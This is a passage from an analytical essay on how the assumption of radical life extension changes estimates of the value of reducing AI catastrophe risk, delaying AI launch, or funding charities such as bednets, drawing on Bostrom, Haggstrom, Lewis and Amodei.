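Those 136 years are not a loss from building AI, because people would not have had them if nobody had built it. We could use certain success as the baseline instead, as long as we measure both options against it. Building AI then falls short by 140 years on average and never building it falls short by 1,360, so the difference is again 1,220.

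At a 10% risk, the mistake makes building AI look about a ninth less valuable. At higher risks, it can make a gain look like a loss. At 60%, the correct gain is 0.40 × 1,400 − 40 = 520 years, but the mixed method gives a loss of 296 years. Someone who mixes the baselines would reject building AI at a risk of about 49% instead of 97%.

The mistake has the opposite effect on safety work. When research lowers the risk from 10% to 9%, the mixed total rises from 1,084 to 1,111.6, so the research appears to be worth 27.6 years per person, almost twice the true value of 14. For each catastrophe avoided, the mixed method adds the 1,360-year gain from success and also removes a loss of 1,400, even though each person only goes from having no years left to having 1,400. This is the double counting that critics of the longevity assumption have in mind.

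### Treating every avoided catastrophe as a success

The figure of 14 years assumes that everyone gets radical life extension if safety work prevents a catastrophe. If the probability of life extension, p, is only 20%, people who escape the catastrophe have 0.20 × 1,400 + 0.80 × 40 = 312 years left on average. Cutting the risk by one percentage point is then worth about 3.1 years per person. For 8 billion people that is 25 billion life-years, compared with 112 billion if life extension were certain.

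The same correction applies to building AI, so an advocate who lowers p in one calculation has to lower it in the other. With p at 20% and a 10% risk, building AI gains 0.90 × 312 − 40, or about 241 years per person, instead of 1,220.

A commenter on Bostrom's post gave an extreme case in which only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires live for 1,400 years. The commenter put the resulting world average at 40.00005 years. It should be about 40.0005, but either way a one-percentage-point cut in risk would be worth 0.4 years per person, the same as if no one's life were extended.

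Two equal cuts in risk can differ in value because p also depends on how people avoid the catastrophe. If p is 60% in the futures where researchers make superintelligent AI safe, a one-percentage-point cut achieved that way is worth 8.6 years per person. If p is 2% in the futures where governments shut the technology down, a cut of the same size achieved by a shutdown is worth 0.7 years per person.

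Failure can be partial too. Bostrom notes that it is far from certain that deploying a misaligned superintelligence (one whose goals conflict with ours) would kill everyone. Suppose half of humanity survived with 40 years left each, an average of 20 years across today's population. If p is 20%, preventing this outcome would gain 312 − 20 = 292 years per person, or 2.9 years for each percentage point of risk. Counting the survivors makes little difference here because most of the 312 years depend on life extension. At ordinary lifespans, counting them would halve the benefit from 0.4 years per point to 0.2.

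In all these cases, the value of a small cut in risk is the size of the cut times the difference between the average years people have in the outcome they get and the average years they would have had in the outcome they avoid. The familiar formula d × N × L gives the right answer only if the first average is 1,400 years and the second is zero.

### Adding the near-termist total to the longtermist total

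A longtermist total normally counts everyone, including people alive today. Adding the near-termist value of preventing a catastrophe to that total would count those people's years twice.

Double counting usually has a tiny effect on the total. With the longevity assumption, the 8 billion people alive today have about 11 trillion life-years left between them. Greaves and MacAskill's lower estimate of 100 trillion future people comes to 8,000 trillion life-years if each lives for 80 years, so the overlap is about one part in 700. Haggstrom's *Full speed ahead!* quotes a much larger estimate from Bostrom in 2013, that cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred times as much as a million lives. That implies at least 10^16 lives, which makes the overlap about one part in 70,000. Estimates of the future's size are too uncertain for either correction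 to matter.

The near-termist and longtermist totals overlap heavily only if humanity's future is short. With a 20% risk to civilization every century, humanity would last about another 450 years on average, and people with radical life extension would live for about 340 years. If the population stayed at 8 billion, people alive today would live about three-quarters of all future life-years. Adding the two totals would then give nearly twice the true value.

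A more common mistake is to treat the two arguments as independent support for the same conclusion, so that if one fails, the other still holds. An advocate might say that reducing AI risk is a priority for the sake of future generations, and that people who don't care about future generations should prioritize it for their own sake. But once the near-termist case includes the longevity assumption, both arguments depend on civilization staying safe and good for centuries after people build advanced AI.

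Suppose there is a 50% chance of such a future, and each argument also needs one further premise that has a 60% chance of being true. Each argument is then 30% likely to be sound. If they were independent, the chance that at least one was sound would be 51%. Because both require that future, the chance is 0.50 × (1 − 0.40 × 0.40) = 42%. Learning that one argument has failed should also lower confidence in the other from 30% to about 17%, since the shared premise may be the one that was false.

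The near-termist case at ordinary lifespans is a better backup, because it doesn't need several stable centuries. It still isn't fully independent, since both cases need a substantial risk of AI catastrophe and work that reduces it. If safety research achieved nothing, both would fail at any lifespan.

### Why convenient agreement looks suspicious

Some people who work on AI risk would be pleased to find that population ethics makes no difference to their choice of cause. Lewis doubted that reducing extinction risk was the best buy on a person-affecting view, and added that "we should be suspicious if it were". A similar suspicion prompted the 2022 Forum post, which tested the claim that people should work on existential risk whether they value future people equally or not at all.

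The worry is partly statistical. Something that is good for one purpose is often fairly good for another, but it is much less often the best for both, because someone looking for the best way to achieve the second purpose would search among different options. The exercise programme that most improves pupils' fitness may also improve their maths grades, but it would be surprising if it improved them more than every tutoring scheme does. Similarly, we should expect work chosen for its effect on the next billion years to do some good for people alive today, but it would take more evidence to show that it does them more good than bednets.

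Motivated reasoning is also a concern. Someone who has spent years on AI safety for longtermist reasons may not want to hear that the work is poor value for money on a view she finds plausible. The longevity assumption can close most of the gap in cost-effectiveness with the best charities, so she has a reason to accept it too easily. It may still be true, but she should check whether she would believe the same forecast if it favoured something she opposed, such as launching advanced AI sooner.

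Bostrom does fairly well by that test, since he didn't use the longevity assumption merely to defend his earlier views. Haggstrom writes that the 2026 paper shocked people who knew Bostrom as a leading advocate of reducing existential risk, because it mostly favours moving quickly towards superintelligence.

The two views can also agree for a good reason, since extinction would both kill everyone alive and prevent every future life. Lewis thought it would not be "wildly outlandish" for reducing existential risk to be the best buy on a person-affecting view, if someone believed the danger was especially likely or cheaper to reduce than he had assumed. But if the two views agree because they rely on the same forecast, their agreement is little evidence that the forecast is right.

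The views also agree less than they seem to. A shelter that kept 10,000 people alive through a pandemic that killed everyone else would save only one person in 800,000, but a longtermist might value it almost as much as preventing the pandemic, for the reason Parfit gave when comparing his two wars. They differ on timing too. Bostrom thinks future generations could justify very long delays, but such delays are much less attractive to people who would die while waiting.

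### Holding both views without adding their totals

A person can take both a person-affecting view and the total view seriously without counting anyone twice. Suppose she thinks there is a 60% chance that the person-affecting view is right and a 40% chance that the total view is. She can weight each view's total by its probability. A year lived by someone alive today counts on both views, so its weight is 0.6 + 0.4 = 1. A year lived by someone not yet born counts only on the total view, so its weight is 0.4. If she added the two totals without weighting them, the first year would have a weight of 2 and the second a weight of 1.

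This method gives the person-affecting view little influence on the result, because the longtermist total is so large that it dominates even at a weight of 0.4. With 100 trillion future people, today's people would account for only about 0.35% of the weighted total, even if they all lived for 1,400 years.

Some philosophers prefer to imagine a moral parliament, in which each moral view has delegates in proportion to how likely one thinks it is to be right, and the delegates negotiate over what to do. Lewis argues that most people should be uncertain about population ethics. The parliament should value reducing existential risk more if the person-affecting delegates, however many there are, consider it good but not the best option than if they consider it worthless. This holds at ordinary lifespans. The longevity assumption would make those delegates value it more, but only to the extent that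 they believe the forecast.

Bostrom used the same image to defend his paper on LessWrong, saying the person-affecting stance might be one component of a more plausible view, or "a caucus in a 'moral parliament'". On that reading, his results show what one group of delegates would ask for, and the other groups still have to respond.

Even a modest compromise between the views can change the decision. The commenter who reran Bostrom's timing model considered a case where the risk starts at 20% and falls each year by a tenth of its current level. If people care only about their own life expectancy, the best time to launch is after 8 months, and they can expect to live about 1,120 years. If they give up 10% of those years for future generations, they can wait 11 years and still expect about 1,008. Waiting that long would lower the risk at launch from about 19% to about 6%.

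### Matching the comparison to the action

A donor who funds safety research usually can't decide whether anyone builds advanced AI, so she should compare AI at its present risk with AI at the lower risk her money achieves. The 40 years people would have without AI enter her calculation only through p, as the years they get if AI is safe but doesn't extend life.

A company deciding whether to drop out of the race is in a similar position if a rival would build the technology at about the same time. If successful AI is certain to extend lives, a company whose AI would carry a 10% risk would reduce people's life expectancy by 28 years by leaving the field to a rival whose AI carried a 12% risk. It would raise their life expectancy by 28 years if the rival's risk were 8%. The figure of 1,220 years is irrelevant to the company's choice, since somebody will build AI either way.

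For a delay, the right comparison is between launching now and launching later at a lower risk. Bostrom adds the years people live before the launch to the years they can expect after it. The second part is the share of people still alive at the launch, times the chance that it succeeds, times 1,400. At his death rate of 2.5% a year before the launch, a one-year delay that lowers the risk from 10% to 9% gives each person:

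0.99 + 0.9753 × 0.91 × 1,400 ≈ 1,243.5 years

That is 16.5 years fewer than the 1,260 from launching now. Research that cut risk by the same amount without any delay would gain 14 years, so we can't value a delay by the change in risk alone.

A permanent ban should be evaluated by comparing building AI with never building it. If AI carries a 10% risk of losing 1,400 years, and life extension is certain if AI succeeds, a ban leaves each person with 40 years instead of an expected 1,260, a loss of 1,220. It would be a serious mistake to say that the ban gains each person 140 years by removing the 10% risk. The table shows how the results change with p.

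| Action | Compare with | p = 0 | p = 20% | p = 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research that cuts the risk from 10% to 9% without delay | AI at 10% risk | +0.4 years | +3.1 years | +14 years |
| A one-year delay that cuts the risk from 10% to 9% | Launching now at 10% risk | +0.5 years | −2.9 years | −16.5 years |
| A permanent ban | Launching now at 10% risk | +4 years | −241 years | −1,220 years |

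These figures are average years per living person, and they leave out quality of life, other catastrophes and future generations. A policy can also belong to more than one row. Safety rules, for example, may both lower the risk and slow development. If they do both, we have to count the people who die during the delay as well as the lower risk.

A temporary pause may turn into a ban. Bostrom thinks this is less likely when a leading developer voluntarily uses its lead to take extra precautions, because the pause ends once a competitor catches up. A government moratorium could last longer than it should. He thinks a strictly enforced international prohibition is the most likely to become permanent, because development could not continue anywhere else.

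Suppose life extension is certain if AI succeeds, and a one-year pause would cut the risk from 10% to 5%. If the pause ends on time, each person gains about 38 years on average. If there is a 5% chance that the pause becomes permanent, each person instead loses about 25 years on average. The pause breaks even when that chance is about 3%.

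## Does the same assumption argue for building advanced AI sooner?

The assumption does argue for building advanced AI sooner, though much less strongly than the best-known model implies. Suppose a woman would live another 1,400 years if AI went well. She loses those years if AI kills her in 2030, but also if she dies of cancer that year because nobody has yet built the AI that would have cured her. Anyone who counts extended lives as lost in a catastrophe must therefore also count them as lost by everyone who dies during a delay.

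### What a year of delay costs

About 62 million people die each year. If successful AI would have given each of them another 1,400 years, a one-year delay loses 62 million × 1,400, or about 87 billion life-years. Cutting the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point saves 112 billion, so the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than about 0.8 percentage points.

The lifespan cancels out of this comparison because it multiplies both the number of people who die waiting and the number who would die in a catastrophe. Raising it from 1,400 years to a million would barely change the break-even point. But delay loses life-years only under the longevity assumption. At ordinary lifespans, AI would not have saved the 62 million, so waiting takes no years from them and any cut in risk is worth waiting for.

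The figure of 0.8 points is slightly too high, since an early launch might also have failed. If the risk starts at 20%, the people who die during the delay would have had only an 80% chance of a long life without it, so a reduction in risk of a little over half a point is enough to justify the delay.

### Launching now, later or never

Bostrom compares humanity to a patient considering a dangerous operation for severe heart disease that will otherwise kill him. His 97% limit on the risk of death from launching now rather than never assumes that success brings 1,400 years of life. If AI adds only 20 years to the 40 people would otherwise have left, the limit is 1 − 40/60, or 33%. It rises to 67% if those 60 years are also twice as good as life now. On LessWrong, Bostrom said it would be highly misleading to read the 97% as an acceptable risk, because the simple model leaves out too much.

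He also considers launching later, once safety research has lowered the risk. In this model, everyone has the same mortality hazard before the launch, m₀ = 1/40, and a lower one after a successful launch, m₁ = 1/L. The risk starts at x and falls by a fixed fraction g each year, which is equivalent to a continuous rate of r = −ln(1 − g). The delay that gives people the most years on average is:

t = (1/r) × ln[ x(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁) ]

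If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, it is best to launch at once. Otherwise, it is best to wait until the risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r). Another month of safety research saves more expected years than people lose by dying in the meantime only while the risk is above that level.

Suppose the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth of its current level each year. Then r is 0.105, and with L at 1,400 the expression in brackets is 0.20 × 0.130 / 0.0243 = 1.07. Its logarithm is 0.071, and dividing that by r gives a best delay of 0.67 years, or about 8 months. The best delay is longer when AI adds less to people's lives.

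| Average years after a successful launch | Launching beats never launching if the risk is below | Best delay | Risk at launch | Years gained over launching at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 | 97% | 8 months | 19% | 0.8 |
| 312 (1,400 if p is 20%) | 87% | 1.7 years | 17% | 1.1 |
| 150 | 73% | 3.3 years | 14% | 1.8 |
| 60 | 33% | 11 years | 6% | 4.3 |

In the first row, the exact launch date hardly matters. Launching at once gives people 1,120 years on average, and waiting 8 months, the best delay, adds less than one year. Even if people could live forever after a successful launch, the best delay would only shorten to about 5 months.

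The speed of safety progress matters more, and the best delay is longest when progress is moderate. With L at 1,400 and a starting risk of 20%, launching immediately is best if the risk falls by 5% a year, because waiting achieves too little. If it falls by 20 or 30% a year, the best delay is about 3 years. If it falls by 90% a year, the best delay is 15 months, because researchers finish most of the work quickly.

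When the danger is high and progress is slow, the best delay under the formula can end while the risk is still high. If the starting risk is 50% and falls by 5% a year, the best delay is about 9 years, after which there is still a 32% chance that the launch kills everyone.

One commenter suspected that people following the model would never launch, because each year they could run it again and find that they should wait another 3 years. That doesn't happen if safety keeps improving, because the risk is lower each time they run the model and the remaining wait gets shorter. Bostrom does see a danger of procrastination if the people in charge are always fairly young and healthy, since each new group of them may have its own reasons to wait.

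### The model has people dying too fast

A constant hazard of 1/40 per year gives people 40 more years on average, but it gets the timing of their deaths wrong. It implies that about 2.5% of people, roughly 200 million, die in the first year. The real figure, based on Bostrom's count of daily deaths, is 62 million, or about 0.76%. Most deaths happen in old age, so a population with 40 years left on average loses few people at first and many more later.

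Only the average matters when choosing between launching now and never launching. But the value of a short delay depends on how many people die during it, and the model's figure for those deaths is more than three times too large. This biases the result towards launching early.

Putting 0.76% into the formula instead of 2.5%, with everything else the same, lengthens the best delay from 8 months to 11 years and lowers the risk at launch from 19% to 6%. Eleven years is somewhat too long, because people now alive will die at a higher rate as they grow older. With a death rate of 1% a year, the best delay is about 9 years. Either delay adds roughly 70 to 100 years to the average life, compared with launching at once.

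The correction also reverses an earlier result. At Bostrom's death rate, a one-year delay that cut the risk from 10% to 9% made each person lose 16.5 years on average. At the real rate, each person gains about 5 years from the same delay.

People differ widely from the average. According to US actuarial tables, a 25-year-old American man has about a 4.3% chance of dying before he is 45. He should welcome a 20-year delay if it lowers the risk from AI from 20% to below about 18%. An 85-year-old woman will probably die within ten years, so a ten-year delay would be bad for her even if it removed that risk entirely. Bostrom concludes that people who are old, sick or poor should generally prefer an earlier launch, and that giving extra weight to the worse off would shorten the best delay.

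### Why a late pause may be better than an early one

The discussion so far has assumed that the risk falls at a steady rate. Bostrom thinks safety progress will be fastest just after developers have a system capable enough to launch. Until then, safety researchers have to work on weaker systems and guess which results will carry over. Once they have the real one, they can test it directly and use it in their research. He supposes that progress is very rapid for weeks or months, stays fast for about a year, and is slow after that.

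In most of Bostrom's scenarios, the best policy under these assumptions is to pause for a few months or years once the system exists. In several, it is also best to reach that point sooner, because a delay then improves safety more than an equal delay earlier. Bostrom sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The argument depends on developers being able to pause at that point. If competition forces them to launch as soon as they can, building the system sooner only brings the danger sooner.

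He also considers what people should do if they don't know how dangerous the system is. They first give equal probability to seven levels of risk between 1% and 99%, which average 50%. In his model, a system with an 80% risk fails a safety test 80% of the time, and one with a 5% risk fails 5% of the time. If they tested the system once at the start, a pass would lower the expected risk to about 20% and a fail would raise it to about 80%. They should therefore decide in advance which results would justify a launch instead of setting a date. But such tests distinguish poorly between a 10% risk and a 20% risk, and that difference can change the best delay by years.

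Pauses can also go wrong in ways the formula leaves out. Bostrom lists 14, including secret development, a shift towards military projects, and a build-up of computing power that makes progress more sudden when the pause ends. One commenter thought most of the list was strawmen. Many of these problems depend on how governments design the pause, and Bostrom says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

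### Are the medical gains predictable enough?

A writer on the Effective Altruism Forum argues more directly against delay. Longtermists usually argue for slowing down because a catastrophe would destroy nearly all future value, while a delay only postpones that value. The writer replies that this holds for an asteroid but may not hold for AI, because AI systems that replaced us could build their own civilization, whose members might be conscious and flourish. Nobody has good evidence on whether that future would be better or worse than a human one, so the writer thinks we should suspend judgement on it and decide based on the interests of people alive today. Those people would die if AI killed everyone but could live much longer if it transformed medicine. The writer thinks they should favour faster development if the risk of extinction is below about 15%, and a delay if the risk is very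 high, such as above 50%.

In the discussion below the post, the writer considers a ten-year pause that cuts the risk of everyone dying from 2% to 1%. At 68 million deaths a year, about 680 million people, or 8.3% of the world's population, would die during the pause. Even if a two-year pause halved the risk, more people would die during it than it would save on average. The other person in the exchange agreed that, if future people count for nothing, pausing is a mistake when it cuts the risk by less than about one percentage point a year, but expected larger cuts.

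The example assumes that AI would have saved all 680 million. That is also a forecast about an unprecedented technology, and the writer offers little evidence for it beyond the claim that an AI able to threaten humanity would almost certainly be able to transform medicine too. Anyone who demands concrete evidence about the values of future AI systems should hold predictions about their medical abilities to the same standard.

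The writer could answer that the two kinds of uncertainty differ. An AI civilization might be better or worse than ours, and we don't know enough to lean either way. Powerful medical AI is much more likely to lengthen lives than to shorten them, so its expected value is positive even if the forecast is uncertain. That forecast also concerns the next few decades, and clinical trials can test it.

This is a fair defence of counting some medical gains, but it supports counting 20 extra years of life much better than 1,400. If we count only the 20 years, the best delay in the example is 11 years even at Bostrom's exaggerated death rate, and longer at the real one. The argument for hurrying depends on the centuries that are hardest to predict. If the writer counts those centuries, they can't easily dismiss longtermism for relying on uncertain forecasts.

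The same test applies to the forecast that a delay would make AI safer. Nobody has measured how much each additional year of research reduces the risk, and the best length of delay depends heavily on that rate.

### Would people agree to the gamble?

Haggstrom objects that Bostrom never mentions consent. He accepts that requiring everyone on Earth to consent would amount to a ban, but he thinks developers should have the consent of "a solid majority of the world's population" before they build superintelligence.

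Haggstrom also doubts that most people want what the model assumes they want. He expects that most people, if asked what risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000, would find the question absurd and wouldn't accept even 1%. An advocate could say that they misunderstand their own interests, but Haggstrom calls that a kind of paternalism, and he rejects it when pursuing long life means a 95% chance that everyone dies. Bostrom set future generations aside for later work, but Haggstrom holds him responsible for choosing to publish this part first, when policymakers might act on it.

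There is some evidence that people value extra life more than this suggests. Bostrom cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over who had to choose between a year in their present health and a shorter time in excellent health. More than two-thirds would give up at most a month. But they were choosing how to spend a year they already expected to have, not whether to risk it, and nobody else's life was at stake.

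A defender of early launch can also point out that a delay affects people who haven't agreed to it. Dying people who want to take the chance have no more say over a pause than healthy people have over a launch. Whether the two cases are alike depends on whether killing people is worse than failing to save them. In the LessWrong discussion, one commenter argued that a scientist who retires a year before she would have found a cure doesn't harm the patients who then die, while a factory whose pollution gives people cancer does harm them. Another replied that a government that stops companies from developing the cure is more like someone who holds a gun to a surgeon's head.

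The second comparison is a stronger argument against a ban than against a company's decision to slow down, since the company forces nobody else to stop. The comparison also leaves out the danger to everyone else. Few people would object to stopping the surgeon if the operation had a 20% chance of killing everyone in the city.

### Who would survive, and in what condition?

Another commenter drew an uncomfortable conclusion from one of the paper's footnotes, where Bostrom says the risk could also stand for the share of humanity expected to die. On that reading, a 97% chance that everyone dies is equivalent to killing 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years. Most people would find the second deal monstrous, yet anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should prefer it to the first, because it leaves survivors who can have children. The problem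 remains at lower risks, since launching after 8 months at a 19% risk is equivalent, in the model, to killing about 1.5 billion people.

Bostrom replied that killing people by lottery may be wrong in a way that allowing technology to progress is not, even if the expected results are the same. He added that a lottery leads to very unequal outcomes, which many people care about. But his first point also weakens the case for haste, because if it matters how people die and not just how many, deaths from ageing during a delay may count for less than deaths caused by a launch.

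The model also leaves out the danger of permanent servitude. Suppose a launch has a 20% chance of killing everyone and a further chance of leaving people in servitude for 1,400 years. If a year of servitude is as bad as an ordinary year is good, launching is still better than never launching as long as the chance of servitude is below about 39%. If a year of servitude is ten times as bad as that, the limit is 7%.

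Commenters disagreed about how likely such an outcome is. One argued that rulers with machines that do everything better than humans would have no economic reason to keep servants, and could give everyone a comfortable life while giving up almost nothing. Another replied that powerful people often want to dominate others for its own sake. Near-termists who want to build advanced AI sooner need some estimate of w, and the models don't include one.

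### Life extension without superintelligence

People would lose less by waiting for superintelligence if medicine could extend their lives without it. Suppose there is a 20% chance that people now alive will live for 1,400 years even if nobody ever launches superintelligence. Without superintelligence, they would then live an average of 312 years instead of 40, and launching beats never launching only if the risk is below 78%. At a 50% chance, the limit is 49%. If the medicine were certain to arrive anyway, no risk would be worth taking for a longer life.

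Waiting could make sense even before the treatments exist. Bostrom imagines that people become confident that the rate of age-related decline will fall by 90% within five years. A 50-year wait for safer AI might then be justified, since five years at present death rates plus 45 years at a tenth of those rates would result in about as many deaths as 9.5 years at present rates.

He thinks such a breakthrough is more plausible if superintelligence is several decades away, but he doesn't estimate its probability. Recent gains in life expectancy give little sign of one. One commenter on an earlier discussion thought that redirecting money from AI research to longevity research could change this, with almost no risk of extinction. The commenter estimated that the AI industry was spending around $200 billion a year on research, compared with less than $10 billion for longevity. The reply was that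 humanity isn't very good at turning money into medical progress on demand.

More promisingly, AI well short of superintelligence might do much of the medical work. Someone who thinks that AI at the level of a very good biologist could cure ageing can't also attribute every death before superintelligence to the delay. If people can use the safer systems for medicine while holding back the more dangerous ones, far fewer people will die because of the wait. Clinical trials would still limit how quickly the safer systems could reduce deaths.

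Some commenters also asked why the paper leaves out cryonics, the practice of preserving people at very low temperatures after death in the hope that they can be revived later. If it works, people who die during a delay might still get their long lives. Bostrom replied that existing methods have at least a fairly good chance of being good enough, but that hardly anyone uses them and the social obstacles are large. For now, cryonics might reduce the loss from delay for a few people, but it barely changes the total.

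### The slowdown that Amodei proposed

Haggstrom worried that Bostrom's paper would encourage Amodei to press ahead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei instead argued that companies must improve the capabilities of their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. He still expects that AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years, and mentions that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later.

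The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports the co-founder's view that even "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. He wants outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments to coordinate globally. He isn't asking anyone to stop training models. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said he agreed about the need to pace development.

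In the timing model, if the slowdown postponed life extension by two years, about 124 million people would die in the meantime. With a starting risk of 20% and the real death rate, the slowdown would be worthwhile for people alive today if it lowered the risk by more than about 1.1 percentage points. At Bostrom's death rate, the reduction would need to be 4 points. If the risk falls by a tenth each year, two years would take it from 20% to 16.2%, a cut of 3.8 points. The slowdown therefore narrowly fails at Bostrom's death rate, but at the real death rate it adds about 37 years to the average life. The delay might also do less harm than these figures imply, because doctors and researchers could keep using the models they already have.

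Amodei's plan and Bostrom's advice differ mainly on timing. Bostrom would do most of the waiting once developers have a system ready to launch, because he expects safety research to go fastest then. Amodei thinks researchers can already learn a great deal from current models, and The Indian Express quotes him calling them "an almost endless gold mine of insight". If he is right, waiting now would improve safety more than Bostrom assumes.

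Haggstrom (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, reports that a follow-up essay by Amodei commits Anthropic to a short wait. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research on making future models more capable. Amodei presents this as an experiment and a small first step. Haggstrom, who thinks companies should stop altogether, finds it hopelessly inadequate. Over six generations of models, the waits would add up to 84 days. Even if they postponed life extension by the full 84 days, they would be worthwhile for people alive today if they lowered a 20% risk by just over 0.1 percentage points.

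## How far should the assumption move the ranking of causes?

The longevity assumption should raise the value of AI safety relative to the best global health charities by a factor of only about 1.5, because a child saved from malaria by a bednet might also live to receive rejuvenation medicine. The assumption favors AI safety much more over causes whose benefits last only a few years, such as pain relief and animal welfare.

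### How large is the multiplier?

If there is no AI catastrophe, the average living person can expect p × L + (1 − p) × B more years, instead of B at ordinary lifespans. Dividing the first figure by the second shows how many times more valuable prevention becomes:

[p × L + (1 − p) × B] / B = 1 + p × (L/B − 1)

If B is 40, L/B − 1 is 34 when L is 1,400 and 7.5 when L is 340, the average when civilization faces a 20% risk of destruction every century.

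| Probability of life extension (p) | Multiplier if L is 1,400 | Multiplier if L is 340 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 10% | 4.4 | 1.8 |
| 20% | 7.8 | 2.5 |
| 50% | 18 | 4.8 |

The table shows that the stability of civilization can matter as much as the biology. Someone who thinks p is 50% but expects a dangerous future gets about the same multiplier as someone who thinks p is 10% and expects a safe one.

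Because the multiplier is linear in p, a donor who is unsure about p can use her average estimate. If she thinks p is equally likely to be 1% or 39%, the possible multipliers are 1.3 and 14.3, which average 7.8, the same as the multiplier for a p of 20%.

### What if later years count for less?

The calculations so far count a year in the 2900s as much as next year. At Bostrom's medium discount rate of 3% a year, the multiplier can't exceed about 1.8, because 1,400 discounted years are worth only about 33 undiscounted ones. Risks to civilization barely change this limit, which is still about 1.7 with L at 340.

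Even 1.8 is probably a little high, because Bostrom's constant mortality hazard undervalues the lives people have now. If there are equal numbers of people at every age up to 80, their remaining years are worth about 21 undiscounted years on average, and the limit falls to about 1.6.

Discounting reduces the value of a better life much less than that of a longer one. Bostrom considers futures in which life after superintelligence is two or ten times as good as now. At a 3% discount rate, these improvements raise the limit from 1.8 to 3.6 or 18. But people could enjoy much of that improvement without living any longer, so an advocate who relies on it is making a separate forecast about prosperity.

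Someone who doesn't discount future years may still think that each extra year adds less value than the one before. Bostrom uses a curve from health economics on which the value of a life is proportional to its length raised to the power 0.74, which makes the parameter for diminishing value 1 − 0.74 = 0.26. On this curve, doubling a person's remaining life makes it about 1.67 times as valuable. That person would need at least a 60% chance of doubling their remaining life to accept the risk of dying at once, so they would refuse a coin flip. Bostrom thinks few people would accept one.

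If we apply the curve to undiscounted years, a life 35 times as long is worth 35^(1 − 0.26), or about 14 times as much. Bostrom cites estimates of the curvature parameter, here 0.26, that range from 0.15 to 0.35, which give factors of about 21 and 10. However, he applies the curve to years he has already discounted and adjusted for quality. With a 3% discount rate and no change in quality, the factor is only about 1.5.

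| How later years count | Multiplier if p is 100% | Multiplier if p is 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Every year counts equally | 35 | 7.8 |
| Diminishing value, parameter 0.15 | 21 | 4.9 |
| Diminishing value, parameter 0.26 | 14 | 3.6 |
| Diminishing value, parameter 0.35 | 10 | 2.8 |
| Discounting at 1.5% a year | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| Discounting at 3% a year | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Discounting at 5% a year | 1.5 | 1.1 |
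| Discounting at 3% and parameter 0.26 | 1.5 | 1.1 |

The factor of 14 depends on extending the curve far beyond any lifespan people have experienced. As a check, Bostrom also uses an exponential curve, which eventually levels off. With his chosen setting, that curve gives a factor of about 7 for undiscounted years. The result also depends on where the curve starts. If it applies to a person's whole life rather than just her remaining years, a 33-year-old's gain is about 19 times as large with life extension as without it.

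A more radical view is that a life is complete at about seventy. Bostrom calls this the "full cup" view, because pouring more into a full cup adds nothing. On this view, dying at 30 is bad, but living to 1,000 is not much better than living to 75. The multiplier is therefore close to 1, apart from any improvement in quality of life and the benefit to people who would otherwise have died before seventy.

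Bostrom suspects that people find this plausible because old age now brings illness, loneliness and the loss of independence. A 70-year-old with a young body, whose friends were also young again, might have as much to look forward to as she did at 20. This is a good reason to keep counting years after 70, but it doesn't show that her thousandth year would be worth as much as her fiftieth. Someone can therefore reject the full cup view and still accept that extra years have diminishing value.

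He distinguishes the full cup view from the "fair innings" view, on which everyone should have the chance of a normal lifespan. If it became normal to live to 500, a fair innings would presumably grow to 500 years, but a life would still count as full at seventy on the full cup view. Both views favour bednets at present, since a child who dies of malaria at two has had almost none of a full or normal life.

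### Bednets gain from longer lives too

The multiplier applies to anything that keeps people alive long enough to receive the medicine. Suppose a child saved by a bednet would live another 65 years without the medicine, slightly more than the 58 years in Hazem's estimate. If p is 20%, the child can expect 0.20 × 1,400 + 0.80 × 65 = 332 years, about 5.1 times as many as before. The average person's remaining years rise from 40 to 312, or 7.8 times as many. The assumption therefore raises the value of AI safety relative to bednets by a factor of 7.8/5.1, or about 1.5.

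| p | AI safety | Bednets | Gain of AI safety on bednets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 10% | 4.4 | 3.1 | 1.4 |
| 20% | 7.8 | 5.1 | 1.5 |
| 50% | 18 | 11.3 | 1.6 |
| 100% | 35 | 21.5 | 1.6 |

Counting radically extended lifespans can raise the value of AI safety relative to bednets by a factor of at most 65/40, or about 1.6, however long people live. Bednets mostly save young children, while AI safety would save people of all ages. At ordinary lifespans, saving a small child is worth more than saving an average person because the child has more years left. Once both can expect to live for centuries, that difference hardly matters.

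A factor of 1.5 is far too small to settle the dispute over cost. On Lewis's inputs, a life-year from reducing extinction risk costs roughly 40 to 70 times as much as one from GiveWell's programmes. Applying the longevity assumption only to risk reduction would cut the gap to between 5 and 9 times. If the children saved by GiveWell's programmes also get life extension, the gap is still about 28 to 44 times. On the estimate most favourable to AI safety, about $9 per life-year, AI safety was already more cost-effective than those programmes at ordinary lifespans, and the assumption only widens its lead.

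The assumption could change the ranking more within global health. *Saving lives near the precipice*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that extinction risk could change how charities rank, because a catastrophe in ten years would leave everyone they had saved with at most ten more years of life. Saving a child would then gain no more years than saving a 50-year-old, while a programme that relieved suffering this year would keep its full value. A commenter suggested that if AI goes well, donors might do the most good by keeping people alive until superintelligence arrives.

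A heart treatment might keep a 70-year-old alive for another ten years. At ordinary lifespans, saving the child gains 6.5 times as many years. If rejuvenation medicine has a 20% chance of arriving within those ten years, and it works on the old, the 70-year-old can expect 288 more years and the child 332. Saving the child is then worth only about 15% more, so the cheaper treatment would usually be the better buy. But if the medicine takes 20 years to arrive, the 70-year-old will have died, while the child will probably still be alive to receive it.

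### What if poor countries get the treatments late or never?

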